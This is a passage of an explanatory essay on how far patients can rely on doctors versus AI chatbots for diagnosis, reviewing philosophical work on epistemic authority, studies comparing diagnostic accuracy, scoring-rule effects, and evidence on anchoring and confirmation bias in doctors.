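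New evidence is the condition that patients can most easily use, especially with a chatbot. They can reread the conversation to see whether they mentioned last year's pain, whereas they can't inspect what a doctor remembered or took into account. If something is missing, Lange suggests giving it to the system and asking for an updated assessment. Patients can do this without knowing how much the fact matters, but they do need to suspect that it might matter. Someone who doesn't know that a medicine they recently took can cause abdominal pain won't think to mention it. Even when a patient adds the fact, the system may not give it the right weight.

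Lange concedes that few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to tell when one of the four conditions applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come closest, if they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and let doctors question unusual results. A patient using a general chatbot can't assume it meets these requirements, so by Lange's standard the default of deferring wouldn't yet apply.

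### Can an AI system be an authority at all?

Some philosophers question whether AI systems can be authorities at all. On several traditional definitions, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them, and it is doubtful that current AI systems have beliefs. Rico Hauswald proposes a broader definition that would include them. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) summarises an authority in this broader sense as anything that provides indications of the truth strong enough that you should believe them. Bell objects that tree rings would then be an authority on the tree's age.

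That definition does seem broader than what people mean by "authority". Its breadth matters less to someone who wants to know how old the tree is, because they only need to know how reliable counting the rings is. Bell doubts that redefining the word helps with such practical questions, and recommends reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human informant, so long as the differences between them don't affect the question. For example, a good track record supports relying on a source whether or not it has beliefs. Reasoning about sincerity doesn't carry over to AI systems, because they may not intend either to tell the truth or to lie.

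In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario and colleagues argue that AI systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires, so high accuracy doesn't make a system an expert or oblige people to believe it. But they think that a person who uses an AI system skilfully can form a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. A radiologist working with an imaging system might qualify, but a patient alone with a chatbot probably wouldn't, because the patient has little medical understanding to contribute.

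Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, criticises the popular analogy between AI systems and human experts, which holds that both deserve the same blind trust because a layperson can't see how either reaches a conclusion. Boisseau denies that sharing some opacity makes them alike in this way. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that AI may be a new kind of thing that can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede (2022) had instead concluded from the same mixture of features that relying on deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, is justified differently from relying on either instruments or experts.

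Majszak and Sartori's distinction is helpful because a source can deserve weight without being an expert. But it doesn't justify concluding "I should trust them equally" from "I can't see inside either of them", because opacity isn't evidence of reliability. If the doctor has a tested record of 90 percent and nobody has tested the chatbot, the patient has a reason to rely on the doctor that doesn't apply to the chatbot, however opaque both are.

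### Does trust need someone who is accountable?

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) raises a problem that better accuracy wouldn't solve. Scientists have to trust their colleagues because they can't check everything they do, and Koskinen argues that this trust only makes sense towards someone who can take responsibility for their actions. Scientists may also rely on instruments they don't understand, as long as someone trustworthy understands them and takes responsibility for them. But no human can fully understand how an opaque AI system reaches its results, and the system can't take responsibility, so Koskinen calls scientists' reliance on it blind. It is blinder than the trust Hardwig describes, where the doctor at least has the reasons.

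Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that science always involves some uncertainty, even when only humans do it, so requiring full transparency from AI may be asking too much. He has a point, and Koskinen accepts that researchers' thinking isn't fully transparent even to themselves. But scientific communities make up for this by training researchers, reviewing their work and holding them accountable if they were careless or dishonest. Peters's reply weakens the demand for transparency, but it doesn't identify anyone who could be held accountable when AI is used.

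Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, goes further and argues that language models can't be epistemic authorities because they can't be held accountable. This seems to conflate accountability with reliability, though a patient might want both. If a doctor and an AI system are each right in 90 percent of comparable cases, the patient should be equally confident in either one's diagnosis, even though only the doctor could lose a licence over it. Accountability still matters for keeping doctors careful and compensating patients. A doctor who uses an AI system can provide some accountability by taking responsibility for the diagnosis, but may still be unable to explain why the system suggested it.

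*Caveat Usor* (2023) describes a less demanding form of trust, an unquestioning attitude that people can have towards a machine as well as a person. Like Kappel's trust, it should give way when warning signs appear. But on this account, actively looking for such signs is incompatible with trust, so a patient who asks for a scan because they are only 79 percent sure has stopped trusting the diagnosis, though they may still rely on it more than on anything else.

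Lange (2026), in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, accepts that chatbots used in therapy don't meet the conditions for trust, but argues that patients can still reasonably give the chatbots' answers as much weight as their demonstrated reliability warrants. He leaves open whether people can keep doing this, because they tend to see a chatbot as more human the longer they talk to it. After months of friendly conversation, a patient may be much more confident in its answers even though its track record hasn't changed.

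## How accurate are doctors and AI systems at diagnosis?

The earlier examples assumed a doctor who was right 90 percent of the time. That is close to what researchers find in hospitals, where recent estimates put diagnostic error at about 6 to 15 percent of patients. Researchers have mostly tested AI systems on written cases and old hospital records. The better models often outscore doctors on these, but people who consult a chatbot themselves do much worse than the chatbot does alone.

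### How researchers count doctors' mistakes

One way to measure doctors' accuracy is to compare their diagnoses with what a pathologist finds after death. *The Persistent Value of the Autopsy* (2004) estimates that autopsies at a typical US hospital in 2000 would have revealed a major diagnostic error in 8.4 to 24.4 percent of cases. In 4.1 to 6.7 percent of cases, the right diagnosis might have prolonged the patient's life.

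The first range is so wide because hospitals choose which deaths to investigate. The high figure applies to hospitals that autopsy about 5 percent of deaths, probably the more puzzling ones, and the low figure is an extrapolation to a hospital that autopsies every death. According to *The autopsy is not dead* (2023), US hospitals once autopsied 40 to 60 percent of patients who died there, but now autopsy fewer than 5 percent. A South African series, *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* (2026), found a major discrepancy rate of 19.1 percent, which also depends on which deaths were examined. Autopsy studies also miss some errors, because they count a diagnosis as correct if doctors reached it before death, however late.

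Reviews of medical records can find diagnostic errors in patients who survive. For *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), two doctors read the records of 347 patients on Swiss internal medicine wards. They found at least one missed opportunity to make a correct and timely diagnosis in 52 patients, or 15 percent. The errors harmed 43 of the 52. In 40 of the 52, the treating doctors had failed to consider the right diagnosis or had considered it too late.

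The two reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error. They gave the same verdict on 86 percent of patients, but mainly because most patients clearly had no error. They differed on 48 patients, and after discussion the team counted 32 of those as errors, which made up most of the final count. Different reviewers might well have found an error rate of 10 or 20 percent.

Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, followed 515 patients from a Swiss emergency department. The emergency diagnosis differed substantially from the later hospital diagnosis in 10.1 percent of them. The researchers call this a discrepancy rather than an error, partly because the later diagnosis may also be wrong. They didn't count cases where nobody could reasonably have identified the illness at the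 first assessment, though whether a case qualifies is hard to judge fairly once you know the outcome.

The emergency doctors had some idea of when they might be wrong. They rated the difficulty of each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and each extra point was associated with 42 percent higher odds of a discrepancy. A patient could therefore get some idea of how likely a diagnosis is to be wrong by asking the doctor how difficult the case was.

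The best-known US estimate is lower. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, a 2022 research review by Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues for a federal agency, estimated that emergency departments misdiagnose 5.7 percent of patients and that 0.3 percent suffer serious harm as a result (figures reported in Springston, *Several Groups ‘Deeply Concerned’ About AHRQ’s ED Diagnostics Report*). Emergency medicine organisations called the report misleading. One weakness is that its overall rates come from three fairly small studies in Canada, Spain and Switzerland.

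Researchers can also give many doctors the same written case, called a vignette, to which they already know the answer. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 25 doctors using their usual reference sources scored a median of 74 percent on six vignettes. The graders gave points for supporting evidence and next steps as well as the diagnosis, and vignette writers tend to choose cases hard enough to be worth discussing, so the score doesn't mean that doctors misdiagnose 26 percent of patients.

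### Doctors and AI on the same cases

Brodeur and colleagues also compared doctors with AI on 76 real patients, picked at random from those admitted through the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Two internists and two OpenAI models, o1 and the older GPT-4o, read the same text from each patient's record at three stages and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time. Software put the lists into a uniform style to hide who had written them, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). Two other doctors then graded the lists. The table gives the share of lists that contained the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

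| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded in 51 of 76 cases and the two doctors in 42 and 38. By admission, o1 led the better doctor by only two cases. With so few patients, o1's true success rate at triage could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 77 percent. The doctors differed from each other by four to seven cases at each stage, so two other doctors might have done noticeably better or worse.

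The graders initially agreed on a list's score only 54 percent of the time. They usually couldn't tell whether a person or a model had written a list, but one grader guessed on about a sixth of them and seems to have been right almost every time. The blinding may therefore have been imperfect, though probably not enough to explain o1's lead at triage.

The doctors' low scores can't be compared directly with the 10 percent discrepancy rate in Ackfeld's study because the two figures measure different things. Ackfeld and colleagues excused doctors when nobody could have identified the illness yet. Brodeur and colleagues counted every list that lacked the final diagnosis as a miss, even when the only information was a nurse's note. Their doctors also couldn't question or examine the patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*,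 the AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro stresses that the task was to write a second opinion, not to make decisions about a patient in real time.

The models couldn't examine anyone either, but from the second stage on, the text included the treating doctor's findings and reasoning, so a reader could do fairly well just by agreeing with them. The experiment is good evidence that o1 could give a useful second opinion on a doctor's notes, but much weaker evidence of how o1 would do if it had to gather the information itself.

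*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' diagnoses with those that doctors had recorded on the wards of a busy public hospital in Johannesburg. The models received scans as well as text. Pairs of specialists agreed on a reference diagnosis for each of 300 patients, and three language models scored every answer against it because there were too many answers for the specialists to grade. All ten models scored higher on average than the ward doctors. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored highest, and the ward diagnosis beat it in at most 18 percent of cases.

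The comparison was somewhat unfair to the ward doctors. They were treating patients in a crowded hospital, while the models read a record that researchers had assembled afterwards. Ward notes often contained no proper differential diagnosis, which accounted for a fifth of the marks. The researchers had also chosen 161 of the 300 cases because the ward doctors and the models disagreed, although the doctors came last on the other 139 cases too. The averages also make some models look better than they were. Anthropic's two Claude models gave no diagnosis in about a third of cases, mostly because the records contained too many images, and the researchers excluded those cases from the models' scores.

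The specialists may have made mistakes too. More senior specialists reviewed 20 cases in which the first panel and the models disagreed most, and Bassett and colleagues took the senior specialists' verdicts as evidence that the models had done better than the first panel. If so, grading the models against that panel understated the models' accuracy, at least in those cases.

Other results depend heavily on the medical field. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026) tested several models on prenatal diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right, but on questions about a particular patient, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points lower than the chief physician. In *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis* (2026), ChatGPT identified 60 percent of 15 childhood rashes,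 Gemini 80 percent and Grok 87 percent. Each model answered each case only once, so those figures can't establish which is best.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview, an early version of o1, 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A newspaper could truthfully report any of three figures as the model's accuracy. Its first suggestion was correct in 52 percent of cases, its list included the correct diagnosis in 78 percent, and its list included something at least helpful in 98 percent.

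In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter rule, giving a model credit at each step only if it chose every correct option and no incorrect one. They took 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, through 29 teaching cases step by step. Each of the 21 models failed more than 80 percent of the questions about the differential diagnosis. But Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers led the study, reports that the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time when they had all the relevant information.

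The physician Peter Attia notes that the models were around 75 percent accurate on the differential diagnosis when given partial credit. A model can score this well and still fail most questions if it must get every option right to pass. If a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get all six right only about 18 percent of the time (0.75 to the sixth power) and fail the other 82 percent.

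Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on a single answer too early, an error called premature closure. That may be right, but a high failure rate doesn't establish it, because a model that lists one condition too many also fails. A better test would give a model new evidence and check whether it changes its diagnosis. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off. They didn't test any doctors, who might have failed just as often under the same rule.

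The Boston study's scoring rule favours long lists instead. Suppose a model had answered Williams's first complaint with appendicitis, constipation, kidney stones, gallstones and a twisted bowel. The Boston study would have counted this as a success because the correct diagnosis, a twisted bowel, is fifth on the list. Rao's graders would have failed it if their answer key had left out kidney stones. Williams himself might have read the first diagnosis and worried about appendicitis.

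Scoring by points can also favour whoever writes more. On five cases about managing patients' care, o1-preview scored a median of 89 percent, and doctors with conventional resources scored 34 percent. allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this gap can't simply be attributed to the model being better than the doctors. A model loses nothing by listing every step it can, whereas a doctor may leave out steps that seem obvious.

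Rao and colleagues found that newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. So the results for o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, probably understate how well current models do on written cases.

### When people consult a chatbot themselves

In nearly all these tests, the models received cases written by medical professionals. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people use the chatbots themselves. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine facing medical scenarios at home, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed in the brain. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group who could use any source they liked. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which are all now old. The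 researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select a striking result afterwards.

When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group.

People didn't always tell the chatbot the details that mattered, and small changes in wording, such as whether a headache had come on "suddenly", could change its answer dramatically. Blackburn (2025), in *Bot-ched advice*, reports that the chatbot often suggested the right diagnosis at some point, but the person no longer considered it a real possibility by the end of the conversation. The chatbots mixed good suggestions with poor ones, and people without medical training had trouble telling them apart. This is Goldman's problem again, except that the novice is choosing between several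 suggestions from one source.

The gap between the models alone and the people using them was much smaller for deciding what to do next, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. The models alone got this right in 56.3 percent of cases, and their users in less than 44.2 percent. So even if users had communicated perfectly with the models, they would often have received the wrong advice, although the model had recognised the illness.

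Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but their scores on written cases can't establish that. Bean and colleagues found that neither multiple-choice tests nor simulated users predicted when conversations with real people would fail. Their participants were also imagining symptoms from a scenario. Someone in real pain could add details that the scenario leaves out, but might also be too frightened to describe their symptoms clearly. Clinicians don't necessarily benefit from a model's help either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), a trial in Kenya, found that giving clinicians help from a language model didn't significantly reduce treatment failures.

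### From an average to one patient

A source's average success rate can differ greatly from its success rate for a patient's main symptom, which the patient usually knows. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* reports that 17 percent of strokes are missed on average, but the rate is 4 percent when the patient has weakness and 40 percent when the patient is dizzy. The rate of missed diagnoses also varies by disease, from 1.5 percent for heart attacks to 56 percent for spinal abscesses.

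These figures are shares of the people who had the disease, so a dizzy patient whom a doctor sends home has much less than a 40 percent chance of having a stroke. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 dizzy patients are having a stroke, and that doctors miss 12 of them and correctly reassure the other 970 patients. Then 982 people go home, and about 1.2 percent of them are having a stroke. That risk is low enough to reassure most people, but they should still know which symptoms mean they should come back.

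An average also hides failures on rare conditions. If a twisted bowel causes one in 1,000 cases of abdominal pain, a doctor or AI system that never recognises it loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Williams had a twisted bowel. Even if the clinic had diagnosed 95 percent of abdominal pain cases correctly, he could have inferred almost nothing from that figure about whether it could recognise his condition.

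Doctors failed to follow up properly on an important physical finding in 30 of the 52 patients with errors in Marx's study. One patient arrived with a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed a skin infection, and when the patient got worse they suspected a clot in the lungs. By the next morning, the skin had changed further and the pain had become much worse than the leg's appearance could explain, and surgeons operated for necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue.

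Doctors can miss such signs even with the patient in front of them, but a chatbot can use them only if somebody reports them. When o1 scored 72 percent in Boston, emergency doctors had already examined the patients and written up the findings. A person typing at home can't assume the same accuracy, because they may not know where to press on the abdomen or what it means if it hurts more when they let go.

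Average accuracy also counts all errors equally. Suppose two sources each assess 1,000 people with abdominal pain, of whom 100 have appendicitis. The first misses 50 of the 100 cases and raises no false alarms. The second misses five and sends 45 people without appendicitis for unnecessary scans. Both are 95 percent accurate, but if missing one case of appendicitis is as bad as 20 unnecessary scans, the first source's errors do about seven times as much harm.

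Brodeur and colleagues looked separately at dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss. In 18 teaching cases, o1-preview's initial lists included a median of 92 percent of these conditions, which wasn't significantly more than the doctors' lists included. With so few cases, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the model's large lead on other measures isn't evidence that it is better at avoiding the most harmful mistakes.

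A patient whose diagnosis is probably right may still need a test if another possible condition would be dangerous to miss. If a missed appendicitis is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, a scan is worthwhile whenever the chance of appendicitis is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. A doctor who is 90 percent sure that the problem is constipation should therefore still order a scan if appendicitis accounts for most of the remaining 10 percent.

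## Why do doctors keep a diagnosis when the evidence turns against it?

A scan helps only if the doctor will change the diagnosis when the result doesn't fit. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) describes a case in which doctors kept their diagnosis despite several scans that counted against it. A previously healthy 44-year-old man had a two-day headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain that looked like cancer or an infection, but a biopsy showed signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis and gave him steroids and another drug that suppresses the immune system. He felt better and went home.

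Over the next month he stayed well, but new scans showed the masses growing. Because his symptoms had improved, the doctors slowly reduced the steroids, and another scan showed further growth. Four months after his first visit he came back disoriented and struggling to speak or understand speech. A second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

A later review of the records found that the "provisional" diagnosis of vasculitis had gradually come to be treated as certain, both in the notes and in the doctors' minds. No new evidence justified this. The pathologist had been unsure about the biopsy, but the doctors treating the patient never fully learned of that doubt, and they lost sight of their own doubts during his follow-up care. They also seem to have given too much weight to his improvement on steroids. Steroids reduce the swelling around brain tumours, so he might well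 have felt better with either disease. If 80 percent of patients with vasculitis and 70 percent of those with a tumour improve on steroids (invented figures), improvement favours vasculitis by only 8 to 7.

An earlier diagnosis probably wouldn't have saved him, since more than 95 percent of patients with this cancer die within three years. But it would have spared him months of the wrong treatment, and he might have chosen to spend that time differently.

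### When is it reasonable to keep a diagnosis?

Doctors shouldn't drop a diagnosis every time a finding counts against it. Suppose a patient is short of breath, and the doctor thinks heart failure is 80 percent likely and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) 20 percent likely. The doctor then gets three findings, each twice as likely with an embolism as with heart failure, and independent of each other once the cause is fixed.

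The odds of heart failure start at 4 to 1, and each finding halves them. The probability falls to 67 percent after one finding, 50 percent after two and 33 percent after three. A doctor is right to still favour heart failure after one finding but wrong to favour it after three, when an embolism is twice as likely. The table compares a doctor who updates correctly with three who make different errors.

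| Doctor | Starting probability of heart failure | How strongly each finding counts for embolism | Findings used | Final probability of heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 80% | 2 to 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Plays down each finding | 80% | 1.25 to 1 | 3 | 67% |
| Starts too sure because of a note on the chart | 94% | 2 to 1 | 3 | 67% |
| Stops looking after one finding | 80% | 2 to 1 | 1 | 67% |

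The doctor who plays down contrary findings shows a form of confirmation bias, which means seeking or interpreting evidence to support an existing belief. The doctor who relies too much on the note is anchoring, and the one who stops looking too soon shows premature closure. All three end up equally confident that the patient has heart failure, so nobody could identify the error from the diagnosis alone.

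Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, make a similar complaint about published experiments. In one, by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, a diagnosis suggested by the patient influenced the doctors' diagnoses. The suggestion may have acted as an anchor, shifting the doctors' first impressions, or it may have given them a hypothesis that they then tried to confirm. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they hadn't asked what the doctors suspected before hearing the suggestion.

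Martínez and Martínez propose giving some doctors a suggested diagnosis and others a meaningless cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", which can only act as an anchor because it doesn't suggest any disease. Half of each group would write down their own hypotheses before the cue or suggestion, and half afterwards. The researchers would also record which tests the doctors order, because ordering only tests that could support the favoured disease points to confirmation bias.

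This would be an improvement, although the two biases may be hard to separate. On the classic account, anchoring includes adjusting too little to new information, and a doctor who does that looks much like one who plays down each finding. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because hiding the note would help a doctor who starts too sure but not one who stops looking.

All three mistaken doctors should still test for an embolism, because a 33 percent chance of a potentially fatal disease is more than enough to justify a test. Testing would protect this patient even though it wouldn't correct the doctors' bias.

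### A label written before the doctor arrives

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for anchoring in the records of US hospitals for military veterans. They studied 108,019 emergency visits by people with existing heart failure who were short of breath. Before the doctor saw each patient, a triage nurse entered a reason for the visit. The entry mentioned heart failure in 4.1 percent of visits and described only the symptoms in the rest.

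The researchers adjusted for the patients' known risk factors and compared visits to the same doctor. Doctors tested for an embolism in 8.8 percent of visits when the nurse's entry mentioned heart failure and in 13.4 percent when it didn't. When they did test, they tested about 15 minutes later on average if the entry mentioned heart failure. They ordered a blood test for worsening heart failure in 78 percent of visits with the mention and 71 percent without it.

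Doctors diagnosed an embolism within 30 days in 1.2 percent of patients with the heart failure label and 1.1 percent of those without it, so a lower risk does not appear to explain why the labeled patients got fewer embolism tests. During the emergency visit itself, the rates were 0.08 percent with the label and 0.23 percent without it. Ly and colleagues conclude that the label probably delayed the diagnosis.

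The evidence that the label reduced testing is much stronger than the evidence that it delayed diagnosis. Only about 4,400 visits had the label, and before adjustment the emergency diagnosis rate among them was 0.05 percent, or about two patients. The labels also weren't assigned at random. Nurses may have noticed signs of heart failure, such as swollen legs, that the researchers couldn't see in the data, and some patients may have told both the nurse and the doctor that it felt like their heart failure again. Even when the label was absent, doctors found only about a fifth of the embolisms during the visit, so most late diagnoses must have had other causes.

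Ly and colleagues call the effect anchoring. However, Martínez and Martínez would take ordering more tests for the favoured disease and fewer for its rival as a sign of confirmation bias.

Clinicians also pass complete diagnoses to one another. According to *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, residents (doctors in specialist training) tended to accept suggested diagnoses, including wrong ones.

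### How a favoured diagnosis colours new findings

Some of the best evidence of confirmation bias comes from how doctors rate findings that favour neither of two possible diagnoses. In *Information Distortion in Physicians’ Diagnostic Judgments*, Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012) gave 102 doctors three patient scenarios, each with two competing diagnoses and opening information that favoured one of them. The doctors then read a series of neutral findings and rated how far each one supported either diagnosis. For comparison, 36 other doctors rated the same findings in random order, without a scenario.

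Doctors who had read the scenarios saw more support for their leading diagnosis in the neutral findings than the comparison group's ratings justified. The distortion was greater when they were more confident in that diagnosis. In the last scenario, the researchers added findings that conflicted with the opening information. Of the doctors who had leaned towards the diagnosis that the opening information favoured, 56 percent stayed committed to it.

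That 56 percent doesn't establish bias by itself, because some of these doctors may have been like the doctor who rightly keeps heart failure after a single contrary finding. Stronger evidence of bias is that doctors who had distorted the neutral findings more were also more likely to stay committed. Small distortions can add up. If a doctor starts out 80 percent sure of heart failure and reads each of five neutral findings as favouring it by 1.25 to 1, the doctor's confidence rises to 92 percent without any real evidence.

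Doctors also choose what to ask. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes an experiment that led psychiatrists to diagnose depression in a patient who had Alzheimer's disease. They could then request more information, half of which supported each diagnosis. Of the 13 percent who mainly sought evidence for depression, 30 percent reached the right diagnosis. Of the 43 percent who mainly sought evidence against it, 73 percent did. The rest sought both kinds equally, and 53 percent of them were right. The psychiatrists chose how to search, so the better diagnosticians may simply have asked better questions.

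*Clinical Reasoning in the Real World Is Mediated by Bounded Rationality* (Ferreira, Ferreira et al., 2010) describes recordings of 16 doctors at work in a Brazilian hospital. When information contradicted a diagnosis, the doctors usually tried to explain it away before they considered alternatives. A heart surgeon, for example, disregarded a patient's complaint of leg cramps because it didn't fit the diagnosis. Doctors found objections from colleagues harder to dismiss than those from patients. One paediatrician defended the general approach, saying that nobody would get through a clinic if they thought about alternatives all day.

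The group was small and the researchers concentrated on complex cases, so we can't tell from the recordings how often this happens. More encouragingly, doctors who had explained away several contradictions often became less confident anyway, which is roughly what correct updating requires. One paediatrician distrusted a diagnosis because too many things about it were "almost wrong", even though none of them counted decisively against it.

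### Are confident doctors less willing to change?

In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) tested this with family doctors in England. The doctors read a short description of a patient, gave a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. They then received more information and could change their minds.

In three experiments, the more certain doctors were at first, the less likely they were to change their diagnosis. In the first, 194 doctors received ambiguous new information and changed their diagnosis 48 percent of the time. In the second, 248 doctors could request up to seven findings that the researchers had designed to be neutral, and they changed their diagnosis 17 percent of the time. The third compared 190 new doctors with those 248. Each extra point of certainty was associated with about 20 percent lower odds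 of a change in the first experiment, 32 percent in the second and 37 percent in the third. At the second experiment's rate, if doctors with a certainty of 5 had a 20 percent chance of changing their diagnosis, those with a certainty of 8 would have about a 7 percent chance.

Confident doctors who keep a diagnosis aren't necessarily being stubborn. In the heart failure example, a doctor who had good reason to start out 95 percent sure and updated perfectly would still be 70 percent sure after three contrary findings. But the more certain doctors also requested fewer findings and saw more support in the ones they got, which is harder to defend.

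Even this is not conclusive, because some of the findings weren't really neutral. In a scenario about constipation, one finding was that there was no blood in the stool, which fits irritable bowel syndrome better than bowel cancer. Doctors given the version that suggested irritable bowel rated the support at 7.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.2 in the cancer version. Part of what looks like bias may therefore be sound medical judgement.

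*Swapping Horses Midstream* (Eva, Link and colleagues, 2010) found no link between how certain doctors were and whether they changed their diagnosis. In the study, 256 doctors saw a simulated patient with possible heart disease and gave a first impression halfway through and a final diagnosis at the end. Doctors were more likely to change their minds if they had less experience, if their first impression was something other than heart disease, or if they hadn't asked about past heart disease. The result may conflict with that of Kourtidis and colleagues because Eva and colleagues used only one case. The link between certainty and keeping a diagnosis appeared in several scenarios, so it is probably real, but it may not hold for every kind of case.

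The results on experience also seem to conflict. In the experiment by Kostopoulou and colleagues, doctors with more than ten years in practice distorted neutral findings less, with an average score of 1.04 compared with 1.78. In Eva's experiment, experienced doctors changed their minds less. Both could be true if experienced doctors read evidence more accurately and also make better first diagnoses, which they have less reason to change. The physician Michelle Lin adds that experienced and inexperienced doctors in Eva's study switched to heart disease about equally often. If so, the extra changes among inexperienced doctors were to other diagnoses, and may not all have been improvements.

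### How often do these biases appear?

Some researchers have looked for these biases and not found them. For their master's thesis, *Biased Thinking in the Face of Uncertainty*, Bondevik and Frotvedt (2018) ran two experiments with a total of 128 Norwegian medical students, using two psychiatric cases. They varied which symptoms came first, then let students choose and interpret further information. They found no sign of anchoring, confirmation bias or unwarranted confidence. The students may have been too inexperienced to form strong early hunches, or the effects may have been too small to detect in a group that size. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an attempt to push residents towards particular wrong diagnoses also failed overall.

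Other figures vary with how each bias is defined. *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* tracked pathologists as they diagnosed a series of cases. The software detected anchoring in 10.7 percent of wrong diagnoses and confirmation bias in only 0.7 percent. It detected availability bias, which means favouring a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, in 32.7 percent. At least one of these patterns appeared in about half of the wrong diagnoses, but also in 21 percent of the correct ones.

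People also see bias in a case more easily once they know how it ended. Martínez and Martínez cite work by Zwaan and colleagues in which even experts on diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases a case contained. The experiments are stronger evidence that doctors sometimes misread findings than that any one bias causes a large share of wrong diagnoses.

### Can doctors learn to resist?

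Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, report that courses on bias have made doctors more aware of it without reducing their error rates. They tried teaching knowledge of diseases instead. In eight Brazilian teaching hospitals, 91 residents practised on cases of either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea, comparing diseases that look alike and studying the features that tell them apart.

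A week later, the researchers showed each resident a case of hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, so that the disease would come easily to mind. The residents then diagnosed six cases that resembled one of these two diseases but were something else. On cases that resembled the disease they had just seen, residents who had practised on that group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, and the others scored 0.24. On the remaining cases, practice made no significant difference. The training therefore seems to have kept residents from being misled by the recent case, without improving their diagnoses in general.

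This is promising, but the protection covered only the diseases they had practised on, and the researchers tested it after just one week. Availability bias also differs from refusing to give up a diagnosis. A resident who wrongly thinks of hepatitis because of an earlier patient may still abandon that diagnosis when a test comes back negative.

Asking doctors to think again is simpler. In *Think Twice*, a trial by Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, 167 doctors who had just taken a Swiss specialist exam diagnosed eight difficult written cases as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. They then returned to each case and gave a final diagnosis. Their average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26 out of 1, and the second look added about two minutes per case.

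One group of doctors had to list evidence against their first answer before giving a final diagnosis. Other groups listed evidence for it, both kinds, or neither. The gains didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the largest, from 0.24 to 0.31, was among doctors who listed evidence *for* their answer. Listing evidence against it should have helped most if doctors keep wrong diagnoses mainly because they overlook contrary evidence. Some earlier studies reported gains of 40 percent or more when doctors spent five to seven minutes working through alternative diagnoses as well, and others found no benefit from reflection.

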